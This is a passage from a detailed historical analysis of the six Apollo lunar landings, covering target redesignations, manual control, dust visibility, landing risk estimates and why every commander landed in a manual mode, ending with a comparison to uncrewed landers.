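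### Whether an earlier change of target would have worked

The system could easily have moved the target past the rocks. From 2,000 feet on a 16-degree approach, each half-degree click forwards would have moved it about 240 feet (73 m), so four or five clicks would have covered the 1,100 feet. Planners had reserved enough propellant to move the target 3,000 feet (910 m) if the change was made at a higher altitude.

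It is less clear that Armstrong would have known to make an early correction. Soon after he started looking outside, he said, "That's not a bad looking area." About half a minute later, at around 600 feet, he called it "pretty rocky". Without the alarms he would have had another minute to study the ground, but from higher up, where he could see less detail. The scale also pointed short of the crater at first, to an area where he thought the landing might be a good one. An early correction could have worked if he had seen the boulders sooner or had decided to avoid the whole area around the crater, but the record cannot show whether he would have done either.

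Armstrong could also have taken over lower down, but by 100 feet the computer would have nearly stopped the craft, and he would have had to get it moving again. Covering 1,100 feet from a standstill takes about 70 seconds if the craft leans 10 degrees forward to speed up and then 10 degrees back to slow down. He would also have begun searching for a landing spot at the height where dust was starting to hide the ground.

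## The five later landings

Armstrong landed safely, but miles from his target. Later crews had to reach particular craters on foot, so NASA needed much more accurate landings. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the missions, planners were nearly certain Apollo 11 would come down within an ellipse 11.7 miles long and 3 miles wide (18.8 by 4.8 km). For Apollo 12 they aimed for an ellipse of 2.6 by 1.6 miles (4.2 by 2.6 km), about an eighth of the area.

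Apollo 12 aimed for a crater about 600 feet (183 m) across, where the robotic lander Surveyor III had stood since April 1967. Several small changes made it reasonable to attempt a landing there. According to NASA's *Apollo 12 Mission Report* (1970), the two craft undocked gently, and the command and service module made the separating burn, which disturbed the lander's orbit less. After lowering their orbit, the crew did not correct the small velocity errors but reported them to Houston, which allowed for them in its next update. The crew also checked the window scale by sighting a star along it. The new keyboard entry, noun 69, corrected the remaining error along the track.

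Eppler writes that Pete Conrad chose the centre of the crater as his aim point because he assumed guidance would miss it. But the automatic path led to a point only about 170 feet (52 m) south and 380 feet (116 m) west of Surveyor. The probe stood halfway up the crater's eastern wall, according to *First Phase of Lunar Exploration Completed*, so the computer was taking Conrad into the crater or onto its edge.

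### Apollo 12's seven redesignations

When the craft pitched forward at 6,989 feet (2,130 m), the crew at once recognised the "Snowman", a group of craters they had studied in training. Surveyor's crater formed its torso, and Conrad spent the approach moving the landing target out of that crater. The times below come from NASA's event list, and the distances come from Bennett's postflight analysis for NASA.

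| Time after high gate | Conrad's action | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 33 s | Target moved right | 436 ft (133 m) |
| 51 s | Target moved farther on | 405 ft (123 m) |
| 55 s | Target moved farther on | 416 ft (127 m) |
| 61 s | Target moved right | 236 ft (72 m) |
| 79 s | Target moved nearer | 221 ft (67 m) |
| About 80 s | Target moved nearer | 183 ft (56 m) |
| 91 s | Target moved right | 78 ft (24 m) |
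| 95 s | Attitude hold | |
| 99 s | P66 begins | |

In the debriefing, Conrad said he had clicked forward once, waited, and decided the craft was "high and fast". In training he had usually tried to land in a small area short of the crater, but he disliked that area, so he looked for another. The distances add up to 750 feet (229 m) to the right and 417 feet (127 m) farther on. NASA puts the total effect at 718 feet (219 m) to the right and 361 feet (110 m) farther on.

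The distances also help show which click size the software used. On Klumpp's typical trajectory, the craft is about 12,900 feet (3.9 km) short of the site 33 seconds after high gate. From there, a 2-degree sideways click moves the target about 450 feet (137 m), and a 1-degree click moves it half as far. The first change was 436 feet, so Apollo 12 still used the older 2-degree step unless Conrad clicked twice and NASA logged both clicks as one change.

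### Conrad's manual phase

NASA puts the start of P66 at 368 feet (112 m), with the craft descending at 8.8 feet per second (2.7 m/s). Eppler puts it at about 500 feet (150 m). According to Bennett, Conrad took over to land closer to Surveyor. He flew past the right side of the crater and touched down near the far rim, about 420 feet (128 m) short of where the computer would have taken him.

To stop that early, he had to brake hard. The forward speed fell from 79 to 28 feet per second (24 to 8.5 m/s) in 20 seconds, which takes a backward lean of about 25 degrees. Planners also wanted him to land at least 500 feet (152 m) from Surveyor so that the exhaust and dust would not contaminate the probe, which the crew were going to take parts from. He landed 535 feet (163 m) away.

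Conrad varied his descent rate. Alan Bean, the lunar module pilot, called out 5 feet per second (1.5 m/s) at 257 feet (78 m) and 3 feet per second (0.9 m/s) at 200 feet (61 m), and told Conrad to come on down. At 96 feet (29 m) the craft was descending at 6 feet per second (1.8 m/s), and Bean told him to slow down. The landing radar lost its signal three times in this phase, for 20 seconds in all.

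Flying by hand also used more thruster propellant. The landing phase took 60.3 pounds (27 kg), compared with 16.3 pounds (7 kg) for the automatic approach. Some of the difference came from the longer time near the ground.

### Dust on Apollo 12

At about 175 feet (53 m), Bean and Conrad noticed dust moving. In the film from Bean's window, it first appears at about 100 feet (30 m), 52 seconds before touchdown, and starts to hide surface detail at 60 to 70 feet (18 to 21 m). Below 40 or 50 feet (12 or 15 m), Conrad could no longer see the ground.

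He had stopped nearly all the drift by then, but he still had to keep the craft upright and let it down. While he looked outside to check for drift, the craft's pitch changed by as much as 10 degrees in either direction without his noticing, and he had to return to the instruments to level it. A 10-degree tilt adds almost 1 foot per second (0.3 m/s) of drift every second. He was looking at the instruments when the contact light came on.

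The drift indicator had read zero when he checked it, so he doubted it. NASA found no fault in it. The computer updated the display in steps of 0.55 feet per second (0.17 m/s), and the craft's horizontal speed was at times below 1 foot per second (0.3 m/s), so a reading near zero could have been right.

Armstrong had been able to see rocks through the dust on Apollo 11. NASA looked for a difference in the soil between the two sites and found none in the photographs, bootprints or core samples. Conrad's engine was producing about 20 per cent more thrust than Armstrong's at 30 feet (9 m), which would have raised more dust, but NASA thought the lower Sun mattered more. The Sun was 5.1 degrees above the horizon, compared with 10.8 on Apollo 11, and the same dust cloud hides much more at the lower angle. The analysis depended on assumptions about how lunar dust scatters light, and NASA accepted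 that a difference in how well the soil held together could have had the same effect.

Conrad stopped the engine 1.3 seconds before the first footpad touched. The descent rate rose from 0.4 to between 3.2 and 3.5 feet per second (0.1 to about 1 m/s), and the craft settled on a slope of 4 or 5 degrees.

### Apollo 14: hills and a walking crew

Apollo 14 was the first mission to land at a site with much relief, in the low, rolling hills near the crater Fra Mauro. Its crew had no vehicle, so their planned walk to Cone Crater depended on landing in the right place.

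Conrad had noticed the thrusters firing far more than they did in the simulator. Propellant was sloshing in the tanks, which had no baffles. The tanks for later flights were already built, so Grumman welded baffles inside them through the openings. According to Eppler, this solved the problem.

After the faults in the abort switch and the radar, the approach was uneventful. Alan Shepard saw Cone Crater as soon as the craft pitched forward, and he moved the target only once. He entered P66 about 112 seconds after high gate. Nineteen seconds later he levelled the craft and began lowering it.

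Eppler puts Shepard's touchdown less than 60 feet (18 m) from the planned spot. Shepard flew by hand for just over two minutes, longer than Conrad, even though he had far less distance to correct. Because the targeting was good, he did not have to search for the right area, but he still had to find a patch of ground for the legs and stop the craft over it.

### Apollo 15: a steep approach and a false correction

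The last three missions used a heavier lander with a longer engine nozzle and carried a car that took the crew up to 10 km (6 miles) away. David Scott's route crossed a 12,000-foot (3,660 m) ridge of the Apennine mountains at a height of 22,000 feet (6,700 m). To clear the terrain, planners made the final approach about twice as steep as before.

The steeper path also affected aiming with the window scale. From a given height, doubling the slope means one forward click moves the target only about a quarter as far, because the line of sight meets the ground at a steeper angle. An error in the computer's height estimate also misplaces the indicated spot by less than half as much. Scott could therefore aim more finely, but he needed more clicks to move the target a long way.

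He soon needed to move it, or believed he did. Shortly before the craft pitched forward, controllers in Houston calculated that it was heading about 3,000 feet (910 m) south of the planned site. The flight director at first opposed telling the crew, but Edgar Mitchell, who was speaking for Mission Control, thought they should know and told them.

Scott could not find Index Crater, his main landmark. The real craters showed far fewer shadows than those in the simulator. With no landmark to check Houston's information against, he clicked four times to the right, which was north, then twice more to the right and three times to bring the target nearer. When he recognised some features, he saw that he was going too far north and began moving back.

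Scott explained in a 2020 e-mail to Eppler that the trajectory had already been corrected for the 3,000 feet when the call came, so he had been on course and corrected the same error a second time. He made 18 redesignations, more than any other commander, some of them to undo his own changes.

Once Scott knew he would not reach the exact site, he followed a rule agreed before the flight to pick a smooth area within a kilometre (0.6 miles) of the target and go straight there. He entered P66 at 400 feet (122 m). He had studied the earlier landings and thought the commanders had levelled off too high and then had to descend again, which wasted propellant. Bean's calls to Conrad fit that description, as do Armstrong's very low descent rates at 75 feet (23 m). Scott kept a steadier descent and landed 81 seconds after entering P66.

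Dust began to hide the ground at 60 feet (18 m). Scott kept his eyes outside while James Irwin read him the attitude and drift from the instruments. Scott therefore avoided looking back and forth between the window and the instruments, which had let Conrad's craft tilt.

It could not show Scott a crater underneath the craft. The crater was about 5 feet (1.5 m) deep and 15 to 25 feet (4.6 to 7.6 m) across, and the craft came down on its rim. The front and right footpads touched at about half a foot per second (0.15 m/s). Scott stopped the engine at once, because pressure could build up inside the longer nozzle near the ground, and the craft tipped backwards and to the left into the crater.

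The last legs hit at 6.8 feet per second (2.1 m/s). A fall of about 4 feet (1.2 m) in lunar gravity produces nearly that speed, so the hole caused the hard landing, not a mistake with the descent rate. The craft came to rest tilted 11 degrees.

### Apollo 16: the highlands

John Young landed about six hours late because of a fault in the command and service module's engine controls. The delay had not made tracking less accurate. Early in the braking phase, Houston asked for a shift of only 800 feet (240 m) along the track, the smallest of any landing that used noun 69.

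Even so, the craft came out of the braking phase heading for a point about 600 metres (1,970 feet) north and 400 metres (1,310 feet) west of the centre of the landing ellipse. Young let it continue until he could see where it was going. As it descended from 4,000 to 3,000 feet (1,220 to 910 m), he used about five clicks to move the landing point south, where his maps showed smoother ground. He made 12 redesignations in all. He did not try for the exact spot, since the crew could drive to whatever they wanted to see.

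Young stayed in P64 down to about 250 feet (76 m), lower than Armstrong, Conrad or Scott had. He was tempted to let the computer finish the landing, but saw that it was taking him into a "pothole", a shallow crater 49 feet (15 m) wide. He flew over it and landed with the rear footpad about 10 feet (3 m) past the rim.

Young's lunar module pilot, Charlie Duke, had a larger part in the flying than earlier lunar module pilots. At 200 feet (61 m) the craft was descending at 11 feet per second (3.4 m/s), compared with a planned 5 (1.5 m/s) and a crew limit of 12 (3.7 m/s). Duke asked Young for "a couple of clicks up". Young did not look at the instruments again below that height. He could see rocks through the dust all the way down, and he could tell his height from the craft's shadow as it moved closer across the ground ahead.

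The Sun climbs about half a degree an hour at a lunar site, so it had risen about 3 degrees during the delay. Young credited the Sun angle for his view of the rocks. This fits NASA's explanation for Conrad's trouble, although the two sites also had different soil.

### Apollo 17: a narrow valley

Eugene Cernan landed at Taurus-Littrow, a narrow valley between steep mountains. Planners could choose it only because earlier flights had shown how accurate the guidance was. An error as large as Apollo 11's could have put the craft on the slopes.

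The lunar module pilot on this flight, Harrison Schmitt, read out the heights and speeds. He was a geologist rather than a career pilot, and the first scientist NASA assigned to a mission. He had more than 1,000 hours in high-performance jets, but some of the test pilots thought this was too little for the job. Cernan disagreed and called him a good co-pilot.

### The six landings compared

A dash marks a missing value, not one that NASA failed to record. The tilt is that of the craft at rest.

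| Landing | Redesignations | Height at start of P66 | Time in P66 | Distance from target | Touchdown speed and tilt | Propellant time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11 | 1, accidental, about 90 ft (27 m) | 400 to 430 ft (120 to 130 m) | 138 s | Disputed: 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) to 4 miles (7 km) | 1.7 ft/s (0.5 m/s) down, 2.1 ft/s (0.6 m/s) left; tilt — | About 45 s; disputed, 40 to 75 s |
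| Apollo 12 | 7, of 78 to 436 ft (24 to 133 m) | 368 ft (112 m); disputed | 106 s | 535 ft (163 m) from Surveyor III | 3.2 to 3.5 ft/s (about 1 m/s) down, 1.7 ft/s (0.5 m/s) forward; 3° pitch, 3.8° roll | About 110 s, estimated |
| Apollo 14 | 1; size — | — | 127 s | Under 60 ft (18 m) | 3 ft/s (0.9 m/s) down, 2 ft/s (0.6 m/s) forward, 1 ft/s (0.3 m/s) left; tilt — | About 60 s, estimated |
| Apollo 15 | 18; sizes — | 400 ft (122 m) | 81 s | — | 6.8 ft/s (2.1 m/s) down on the last legs; 11° | — |
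| Apollo 16 | 12; sizes — | About 250 ft (76 m) | About 55 s, estimated | — | 1.8 ft/s (0.5 m/s) down, doubtful; tilt — | — |
| Apollo 17 | Fewer than 18; sizes — | — | — | — | Softer than Apollo 15, by Irwin's account; tilt — | — |

Astronomy's *Apollo 12 50 years later* (2019) gives the larger figure for Apollo 11's miss. Conrad kept away from Surveyor on purpose, so Apollo 12's distance does not measure error.

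The propellant estimates are rough. On Apollo 12, Bean read out 8 per cent about 55 seconds before touchdown. NASA calculated for Apollo 11 that each percentage point allowed about 20 seconds of firing. At that rate, Conrad landed with roughly 110 seconds left, though rounding in the gauge could change this by 20 seconds. On Apollo 14, about 20 seconds before touchdown, Houston told the crew they had 60 seconds until the deadline for landing or aborting. They therefore landed about 40 seconds before the deadline, with propellant for another 20 seconds beyond it if the Apollo 11 rule still applied.

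Apollo 16's touchdown speed looks too low. The probes under the footpads were 68 inches (1.7 m) long, and a free fall of 4 inches (10 cm) is enough to reach 1.8 feet per second. The figure is probably the craft's speed when the contact light came on, before the final drop.

### Whether anyone used the automatic option

After Conrad's blind descent, NASA planned to give Apollo 13's commander an automatic way to stop the lander's horizontal drift. The option, P66 Auto, became available on Apollo 14, and the last four commanders could switch to it if they lost sight of the ground.

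There is no sign that any of the five later commanders landed in automatic mode. In Eppler's account, Shepard switched to attitude hold and stopped the drift himself. Scott did the same, then used clicks of the rate-of-descent switch to control his descent through the dust. Young compared his last 200 feet to flying the training vehicle on Earth. Eppler also says that all the landings used the same manual mode, but such a general remark is weak evidence of what Cernan did. A recording of the mode switch would be stronger evidence than the lack of any mention of it.

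Apollo 14's touchdown gives a little more support, because the craft was still moving across the ground at about 2.2 feet per second (0.7 m/s). P66 Auto removes roughly a quarter of a steady drift on each two-second pass, so ten seconds of it should have left less than half a foot per second (0.15 m/s), apart from any error in the computer's velocity estimate.

### What better targeting left to the commander

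On Apollo 11 the commander had to find a landing spot in an area he did not recognise. By Apollo 14 the computer could bring the craft to the right hillside, and the commander only had to choose which side of a crater to land on. Where the times are known, the manual phase also became shorter on Apollo 15 and 16, partly because the crews no longer had to land at an exact point and partly because Scott aimed to avoid levelling off early.

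Choosing the target still took plenty of work. Scott and Young made more redesignations than Conrad, although they had better tracking and less need for precision. Better navigation did not reduce the number of redesignations, because commanders used them to avoid rough ground as well as to correct errors. On Apollo 15, Scott also used them to correct an error that was no longer there. Mitchell's call would not have changed the computer's target by itself, since no one had typed it in. Scott acted on it because his job was to improve on the computer's estimate of where he was going, and for half a minute he had nothing outside the window to check the call against.

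Closer to the ground, the errors in speed and attitude were small, and the other crew member often caught them. Bean told Conrad to speed up and then to slow down, and Duke noticed that Young was descending too fast. Neither Bean nor Duke could help their commanders judge the ground behind and below the craft. Young's rear footpad missed a crater by 3 metres, and Scott's landed in one.

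## Why every commander landed in a manual mode

The lunar module could have landed itself, according to both the designers of its guidance and Scott, one of the commanders. Klumpp called his 1966 design an automatic descent and landing system. In *The Apollo Guidance Computer*, the transcript of a 1982 talk, Scott said that the whole landing could have been automatic but that "nobody ever did it."

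There are three common explanations. The commander could see the ground, which the computer could not do. A pilot who was already steering could respond to a problem sooner than one who had to take over close to the surface. The commanders were also pilots who wanted to make the landing themselves and be responsible for it. All three explanations can be true. They differ most over the last 50 feet (15 m), when the commander had already chosen his landing spot and nearly stopped above it.

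### The ground the computer could not see

NASA could not avoid the problem by picking a smooth site. According to Moonviews' *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon Chapter 5.5*, a repost of NASA's own account, pictures from the Lunar Orbiter probes showed no area smooth enough to meet the original landing criteria. A few areas came close, and according to the same account, landings there were possible because skilled pilots could make last-minute corrections.

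In the summer of 1968, a group in Houston led by John Sevier studied hundreds of possible landing sites. From survey photographs, they concluded that the lander would overturn in 7 of every 100 hands-off landings, and they thought a pilot would do better. This account comes from American Spacecraft's *Trip to Tranquility*, which reproduces a chapter of a NASA history. It gives no overturn rate for piloted landings.

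The 7 per cent figure is hard to trace further. The chapter's endnote lists a Kodak report, a memo on the naming of landing sites, and a telephone interview with Sevier in June 1971. The cited pages of the Kodak report, *Final Report Phase IV Lunar Photo Study* (Hustler and Lauroesch, 1969), describe films and mapping methods but give no estimate of overturning. The number therefore probably came from Sevier, speaking almost three years after the study. His assumptions about touchdown speed, slopes and rocks were not passed on with it.

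The Kodak films show how the group could have judged what a pilot would see. Hustler and Lauroesch built a model 10 feet (3 m) square of part of Sinus Medii, a candidate landing site, at a scale of about 1 to 50. Their contour map did not show the smallest craters, so they added 370 at random, representing craters 2 to 4 feet (0.6 to 1.2 m) wide on the Moon. They then filmed the view from the lunar module's window over about the last minute of the approach, using a lamp to represent the Sun at 5 or 12 degrees above the horizon. Some films showed an approach straight to the planned site, and others showed a diversion to a second site.

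According to American Spacecraft, the analysts used a model of this kind to show that pilots could recognise steep slopes and craters early enough, and with enough fuel left, to fly past them. The filmed approaches followed a fixed path that no pilot steered, so they could test recognition but could not show how often a pilot would land safely.

NASA's engineers made another estimate when they certified the landing gear. *Lunar Module Landing Gear Subsystem* (Rogers, 1972) describes simulated touchdowns on ground with slopes, bumps and hollows drawn from the statistics of Lunar Orbiter photographs. The engineers used the candidate site with the worst slopes and assumed that nobody on board chose the landing spot. They took touchdown speeds and attitudes from pilots' landings in a simulator. They also assumed that the footpads could not slide, which made the results pessimistic. A craft was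 about to topple when its centre of mass was directly above the line between two neighbouring footpads.

| Case | Chance of an unstable landing |
|---|---|
| Engine stopped when the probes touch, all slopes | 3.3% |
| Engine stopped when the probes touch, slopes over 12° left out | 0.2% |
| Engine kept on until the footpads touch, all slopes | 1.4% |
| Hands-off landing, as Sevier's group estimated it | 7% |

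Sevier's figure is at least twice as high as the engineers', and we can't tell why without knowing his assumptions. The engineers' figures are more useful because they come close to isolating how much the choice of ground reduced the risk. Leaving out slopes steeper than 12 degrees cut the predicted risk of failure from about 1 in 30 to 1 in 500, so at least 31 of every 33 predicted failures were on the steeper ground.

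A commander could gain the full estimated benefit only by spotting every 12-degree slope from the air, including one made by a small crater under a single leg. Scott's craft came to rest tilted 11 degrees because of a crater he had not seen. Still, the estimate supports the simplest explanation for the manual landings, which is that someone had to look at the ground and the computer had no way to see it.

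### Choosing the ground without steering to it

The commander did not have to fly manually to look at the ground. He could have moved the target to a better spot with clicks of his hand controller and let the computer fly there, which was Klumpp's original idea.

On Apollo 16, moving the computer's target would probably have worked. Young took over at about 250 feet (76 m) because the computer was bringing him down in a crater 49 feet (15 m) wide. If he was looking at its centre along a line 35 degrees below horizontal, a guess consistent with the steeper approach of the later missions, the centre was 357 feet (109 m) ahead of him. Four clicks forwards, at 1 degree each, would have reduced the angle to 31 degrees and moved the target 59 feet (18 m) farther on, to about 34 feet (10 m) beyond the rim. The footpads stood 14 feet (4.3 m) from the craft's centre line, so the nearest one would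 have cleared the rim by about 20 feet (6 m), twice the clearance of Young's rear footpad in the actual landing.

For Conrad, clicking would have been much less practical. After seven changes of target, the computer would have taken him about 420 feet (128 m) beyond where he landed. From the planned position 500 feet (152 m) up and 1,200 feet (366 m) short of the site, bringing the target 420 feet nearer would have meant steepening the line of sight from 22.6 to 32.6 degrees. With the half-degree clicks that Apollo 12 probably used, that would have taken 20 clicks in a few seconds. It was far easier to tilt the lander back and watch the ground slow down.

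Armstrong's case lies between theirs, since a few clicks would have been enough if he had recognised the danger in time.

Hand steering also let the commander change his mind continuously instead of waiting for the craft to settle after each click, an advantage these sums don't include. NASA's planners assumed early on that a pilot would want both methods. Astronautix's *Study of manual control of the Apollo LEM* describes a simulator study in Houston in which a pilot who disliked the site from 1,000 feet (305 m) would normally give the computer the coordinates of a new one and then take over by hand.

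The computer could not detect obstacles on the surface, so a commander had to stay involved down to the last hundred feet or so. This limitation explains the use of a manual mode well on Apollo 12, fairly well on Apollo 11, and not so well on Apollo 16, where a few clicks of the hand controller would have moved the computer's landing point far enough.

### Staying ahead of a failure

One reason Scott gave for landing manually was that there would be no time to correct a problem near the ground. "You stay ahead of that problem by flying it manually," he said.

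A rough calculation shows what he meant. Suppose a fault in automatic guidance leaned the craft 20 degrees to one side, the largest lean the later automatic mode could command. The craft would gain 1.9 feet per second (0.6 m/s) of sideways speed every second. After two seconds it would be moving sideways at 3.9 feet per second, almost the 4 feet per second (1.2 m/s) the landing gear was built to take. The commander would then have to lean the craft the other way for about two seconds to stop the drift, and would need further time to bring it upright.

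At 100 feet, descending at 3 feet per second (0.9 m/s), the commander would have half a minute to do all this, but at 10 feet (3 m) he would have only three seconds, which is not enough. If he was already steering, the guidance computer no longer controlled the lander's tilt, so this fault could not happen.

Hand steering would not have helped with every fault, though. Scott's own example of a bad failure was a computer that used the engine to drive the craft into the ground. In P66 the computer still controlled the engine, so a commander steering by hand was as exposed to a throttle fault as one who had left everything in automatic. Either would have had to notice the fault and switch the throttle to manual. A complete computer failure would also have disabled the normal stick commands.

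Scott knew that the stick sent its commands through the same computer to the same thrusters, so he told the audience, "You are probably fooling yourself." He thought the result was not very different from the computer flying alone, but that manual control felt different.

Steering by hand also carried a risk. Conrad's craft pitched by as much as 10 degrees without his noticing while he searched for the ground through the dust. That is half the lean in the example above, and the pilot caused it. Whether hand steering made the last few seconds safer therefore depends on whether a guidance fault or a pilot's lapse was more likely in that time. Scott recalled no real failure of the Apollo computer in ten years of working with it. The six landings included at least one pilot's lapse, but it did no harm.

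### Practice, and what it cost

The argument that the commanders were ready depends on their extensive practice. They flew the descent repeatedly in simulators, where they could rehearse using the computer, responding to alarms and talking to Houston. But these simulators did not move, so they could not reproduce the feel of a craft that had to tilt to slow down.

For that, NASA used a free-flying trainer developed from the earlier research vehicle. It was an open frame with a pilot's seat and an upright jet engine in the middle that held up five-sixths of its weight. Small rockets supplied the remaining lift and turned the frame, so the pilot felt roughly what he would feel on the Moon. The craft had no wings, and if it tipped too far, the pilot had a second or two to eject.

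NASA lost three of the five training vehicles in crashes. In May 1968, fourteen months before Apollo 11, Armstrong lost control of one and ejected a few hundred feet up. Joe Algranti, a NASA test pilot, ejected from another that December, and Stuart Present from a third in January 1971. All three men survived, and NASA kept using the trainer until shortly before the last landing.

The training makes the commanders' choice more sensible, since each of them was asking himself to do something he had done many times.

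The training also makes the choice harder to interpret. NASA would not have trained its lunar commanders on such a dangerous machine if it had expected the computer to land them. By the time a commander reached 500 feet above the Moon, NASA had spent years preparing him to land by hand, and preferring an automatic landing would have gone against nearly everything he had rehearsed. The danger of the training counts against landing by hand, but NASA could not have avoided all of it by choosing automatic landings, because commanders would still have needed practice to take over in an emergency.

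### Pilots, engineers and who answered for the landing

*Digital Apollo*, by the MIT historian of engineering David Mindell, is the best-known account of the third explanation. It starts from Armstrong's takeover and uses it to examine how people and computers shared the work throughout the programme. The publisher's summary, as copied on Douban, describes six commanders who each "seized control from the computer" and emphasizes the astronauts' desire to control their spacecraft.

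According to Spitzmiller, in *Book Review* (2014), Mindell traces that desire back through decades of aviation. Autopilots challenged the pilot's authority first, and then the rocket planes of the 1950s flew too fast for unaided human reactions. Mindell contrasts the roles of chauffeur and airman. When NASA chose its first astronauts, other pilots mocked them as "spam in a can", passengers in a capsule that flew itself. In this account, control of the landing mattered because it determined what kind of job an astronaut had.

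Eppler thinks everyone in the business should read Mindell's book, and Spitzmiller admires it too, but suspects Mindell of a slight bias towards the machine. Spitzmiller accepts the book's central technical point, that the computer flew the so-called manual landings by carrying out the pilot's commands. The computer did control the thrusters and the engine, but the commander still chose where the craft landed.

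NASA's engineers had planned the approach around a switch to manual steering near 500 feet, so the word "seized" is misleading in suggesting that six men overruled a plan. If professional pride influenced the switch, it did so mostly through the design of the mission, years before anyone reached the Moon. The publisher's summary also repeats the mistaken idea that Armstrong took over because of the program alarm.

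Scott's talk is the best evidence that the commanders' identity as pilots still mattered. He said he liked and believed in computers, but "it ain't going to land me on the moon." If anything went wrong, he wanted the mistake to be his.

Scott landed in a manual mode even though he knew the guidance computer well. He had studied at MIT, written his thesis at the Instrumentation Laboratory, and represented the astronauts there while its engineers designed the Apollo guidance system. Before Apollo 9 he asked them for a program that would keep the spacecraft's cameras pointing straight down, and they supplied it within days. On that flight he steered the command and service module by hand through a burn of several minutes, following needles driven by the computer, and he remembered this as one of the fun things he got to do.

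Spitzmiller writes that the astronauts did not like being at the mercy of a computer, while Scott says that they had great confidence in it. These accounts are compatible, because a commander can believe that a machine will probably work and still want to be the one responsible when two lives depend on the next minute. Even a perfect reliability record would not remove that wish, because it does not come from doubting the machine.

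According to notes on a lecture by Eyles, one of the programmers, NASA wanted a balance between leaving everything to the computer and making the crew check readouts and adjust things all the time. Eyles also found that the landing crews differed widely in personality, from formal to easy-going and from open to distant. Because the commanders all landed in a manual mode despite these differences, their shared profession and training are a better explanation than individual temperament.

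### The case for an automatic touchdown

Landing by hand took extra time. On Klumpp's typical trajectory, an undisturbed craft needs about 70 seconds to descend from 500 feet to the surface. Armstrong took about a minute longer, which used roughly 470 to 560 pounds (210 to 250 kg) of propellant if he burned it at the rate for hovering.

Most of that went into finding a new place to land, however, and a commander who had to search would have used propellant in any mode. A practised pilot did not have to be slow if the ground was acceptable. Scott took 81 seconds from 400 feet (122 m), perhaps 15 more than the computer would have taken.

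Dust is a better reason to land automatically. According to Rogers, the lunar module had to be able to land in zero visibility. Apollo 12 came close to doing so in the last seconds of its descent. A commander who cannot see the surface has to steer by the speeds on his instruments. Those speeds come from the same accelerometers and radar that the automatic mode uses, so if he steers himself, he keeps every measurement error and adds his own. On Apollo 12, for example, Conrad doubted his drift indicator, but NASA found no fault in it.

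Thinner dust could mislead a pilot too, as it may have misled Armstrong. The automatic mode did not look at the dust at all.

An automatic mode would have brought only a modest gain. On the three flights with usable figures, the craft touched down moving sideways or forwards at about 2 feet per second (0.6 m/s), half of what the landing gear could take. An automatic mode might have removed most of that motion, leaving whatever error was in the speed measurements. It would not have kept Scott's craft off the crater rim, because it would have stopped the drift and lowered the craft straight down regardless of the terrain below.

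The case is therefore strongest for a mixed landing, in which the commander would pick the spot, by clicks or by hand, and bring the craft nearly to a stop above it. He would then return the steering to the computer before dust obscured the surface, but keep control of the descent rate. The software allowed this from Apollo 14 onwards.

### What six identical choices can show

The fact that all six commanders landed in a manual mode doesn't show why they did, because every explanation predicts the same result. The six cases were also not independent, since the commanders were all career pilots from one astronaut corps, trained on the same machines for the same procedure, and each could study what the earlier ones had done. A commander from another background would have made a useful comparison, but NASA never flew one, and Harrison Schmitt, the only scientist to land, was not in command.

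The six safe landings are also weak evidence that manual control was necessary, because six automatic landings would probably have succeeded too. If each had carried Sevier's 7 per cent risk of tipping over, the chance of all six staying upright would have been 0.93⁶, or about 65 per cent. With the landing-gear engineers' figure of 3.3 per cent, it would have been 82 per cent.

The timing of the commanders' choices is more informative than the count. A commander who steered only because he could see the ground had little reason to keep steering once dust hid it. The last four commanders could have handed the steering back to the computer at that point, and there is no sign that any of them did. Scott kept looking outside as the dust thickened, so the view may still have been useful to him. But the reasons he gave in 1982, that he wanted to stay ahead of trouble and to be responsible for the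 result, fit those last seconds better than the computer's inability to see the ground does.

Caution could also explain why every commander landed in a manual mode. No crew had ever landed in the new automatic mode, and 50 feet above the Moon would have been a risky time to switch to it for the first time. If each commander reasoned this way, the mode would have remained untried for the next one.

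None of the six commanders appears to have planned an automatic touchdown. Scott said that "we all felt" a commander should have his hands on the stick, though he was speaking for the others ten years after the last flight. Young, however, was tempted to let the computer finish the landing, and might have done so on smoother ground.

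## Comparing Apollo with landers that have no crew

Even if Young had let the computer finish Apollo 16's descent, people would still have done much of the work of landing. The crew had already allowed the engine to light and accepted the radar data, and Houston and Young had both moved the target. A lander with no crew needs a substitute for each of these steps, so comparing it with Apollo one function at a time makes more sense than asking whether Apollo's computer "could have landed".

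| Authority | Who held it on Apollo | What an uncrewed lander needs |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Planners before launch, then Houston and the crew by keyboard (from Apollo 12), then the commander from high gate | A stored site, a way to recognise the ground around it, and software that can choose another spot |
| Steering | Computer, then the commander through the autopilot from roughly 500 ft (150 m) | Computer all the way down |
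| Thrust | Computer, with the commander choosing the descent rate in P66 | Computer, including the choice of descent rate |
| Judging the ground | Commander, by eye | Cameras or laser sensors, and limits on slope and roughness |
| Interpreting faults | Crew and Mission Control | Cross-checks between sensors, and responses written before launch |
| Abort | Commander, or the flight director in Houston | Stored rules for stopping the descent while that is still possible, and for carrying on when it is not |

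Landing without a crew would require the least new capability in steering and thrust, since Apollo's computer could already control both down to the surface. But no commander is known to have let it steer through the last hundred feet, so the Apollo flights provide almost no evidence about automatic steering at that stage. NASA's robotic Surveyor landers provide more, since five of them touched down automatically between 1966 and 1968, though they could not look for a better landing spot.

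### Recognising the place

Ragsdale puts the usual drift in the Apollo computer's position estimate at less than a mile (1.6 km) an hour, and the accuracy of tracking from Earth at about a tenth of a mile (160 m). On Apollo 11, the last tracking update came about two hours before landing. People detected the remaining error, either in Houston from the radio signal or in the cabin by recognising craters.

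Terrain matching does the same job with a camera:

1. The camera photographs the ground during the descent.
2. From the estimated position, height and attitude, the computer predicts which part of a stored map should be in the picture.
3. It shifts the picture across the map until the craters line up.
4. The size of the shift gives the error in position, and the computer corrects its estimate.

The last step does more than Apollo's keyboard entry, which moved only the target. JAXA, the Japanese space agency, used crater matching on its SLIM lander in January 2024. It reported that at a height of 50 metres (164 feet), SLIM was within about 10 metres (33 feet) of its intended path.

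Terrain matching would have corrected the position error that brought Apollo 11 to West Crater, but a lander with an exact position can still come down on a boulder too small for its map. Ragsdale thinks the craft would probably have crashed under P65 because its position was wrong by about 4 miles. This treats two problems as one, since the wrong position took the craft to rough ground but the ground itself could have wrecked it.

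### Judging the ground

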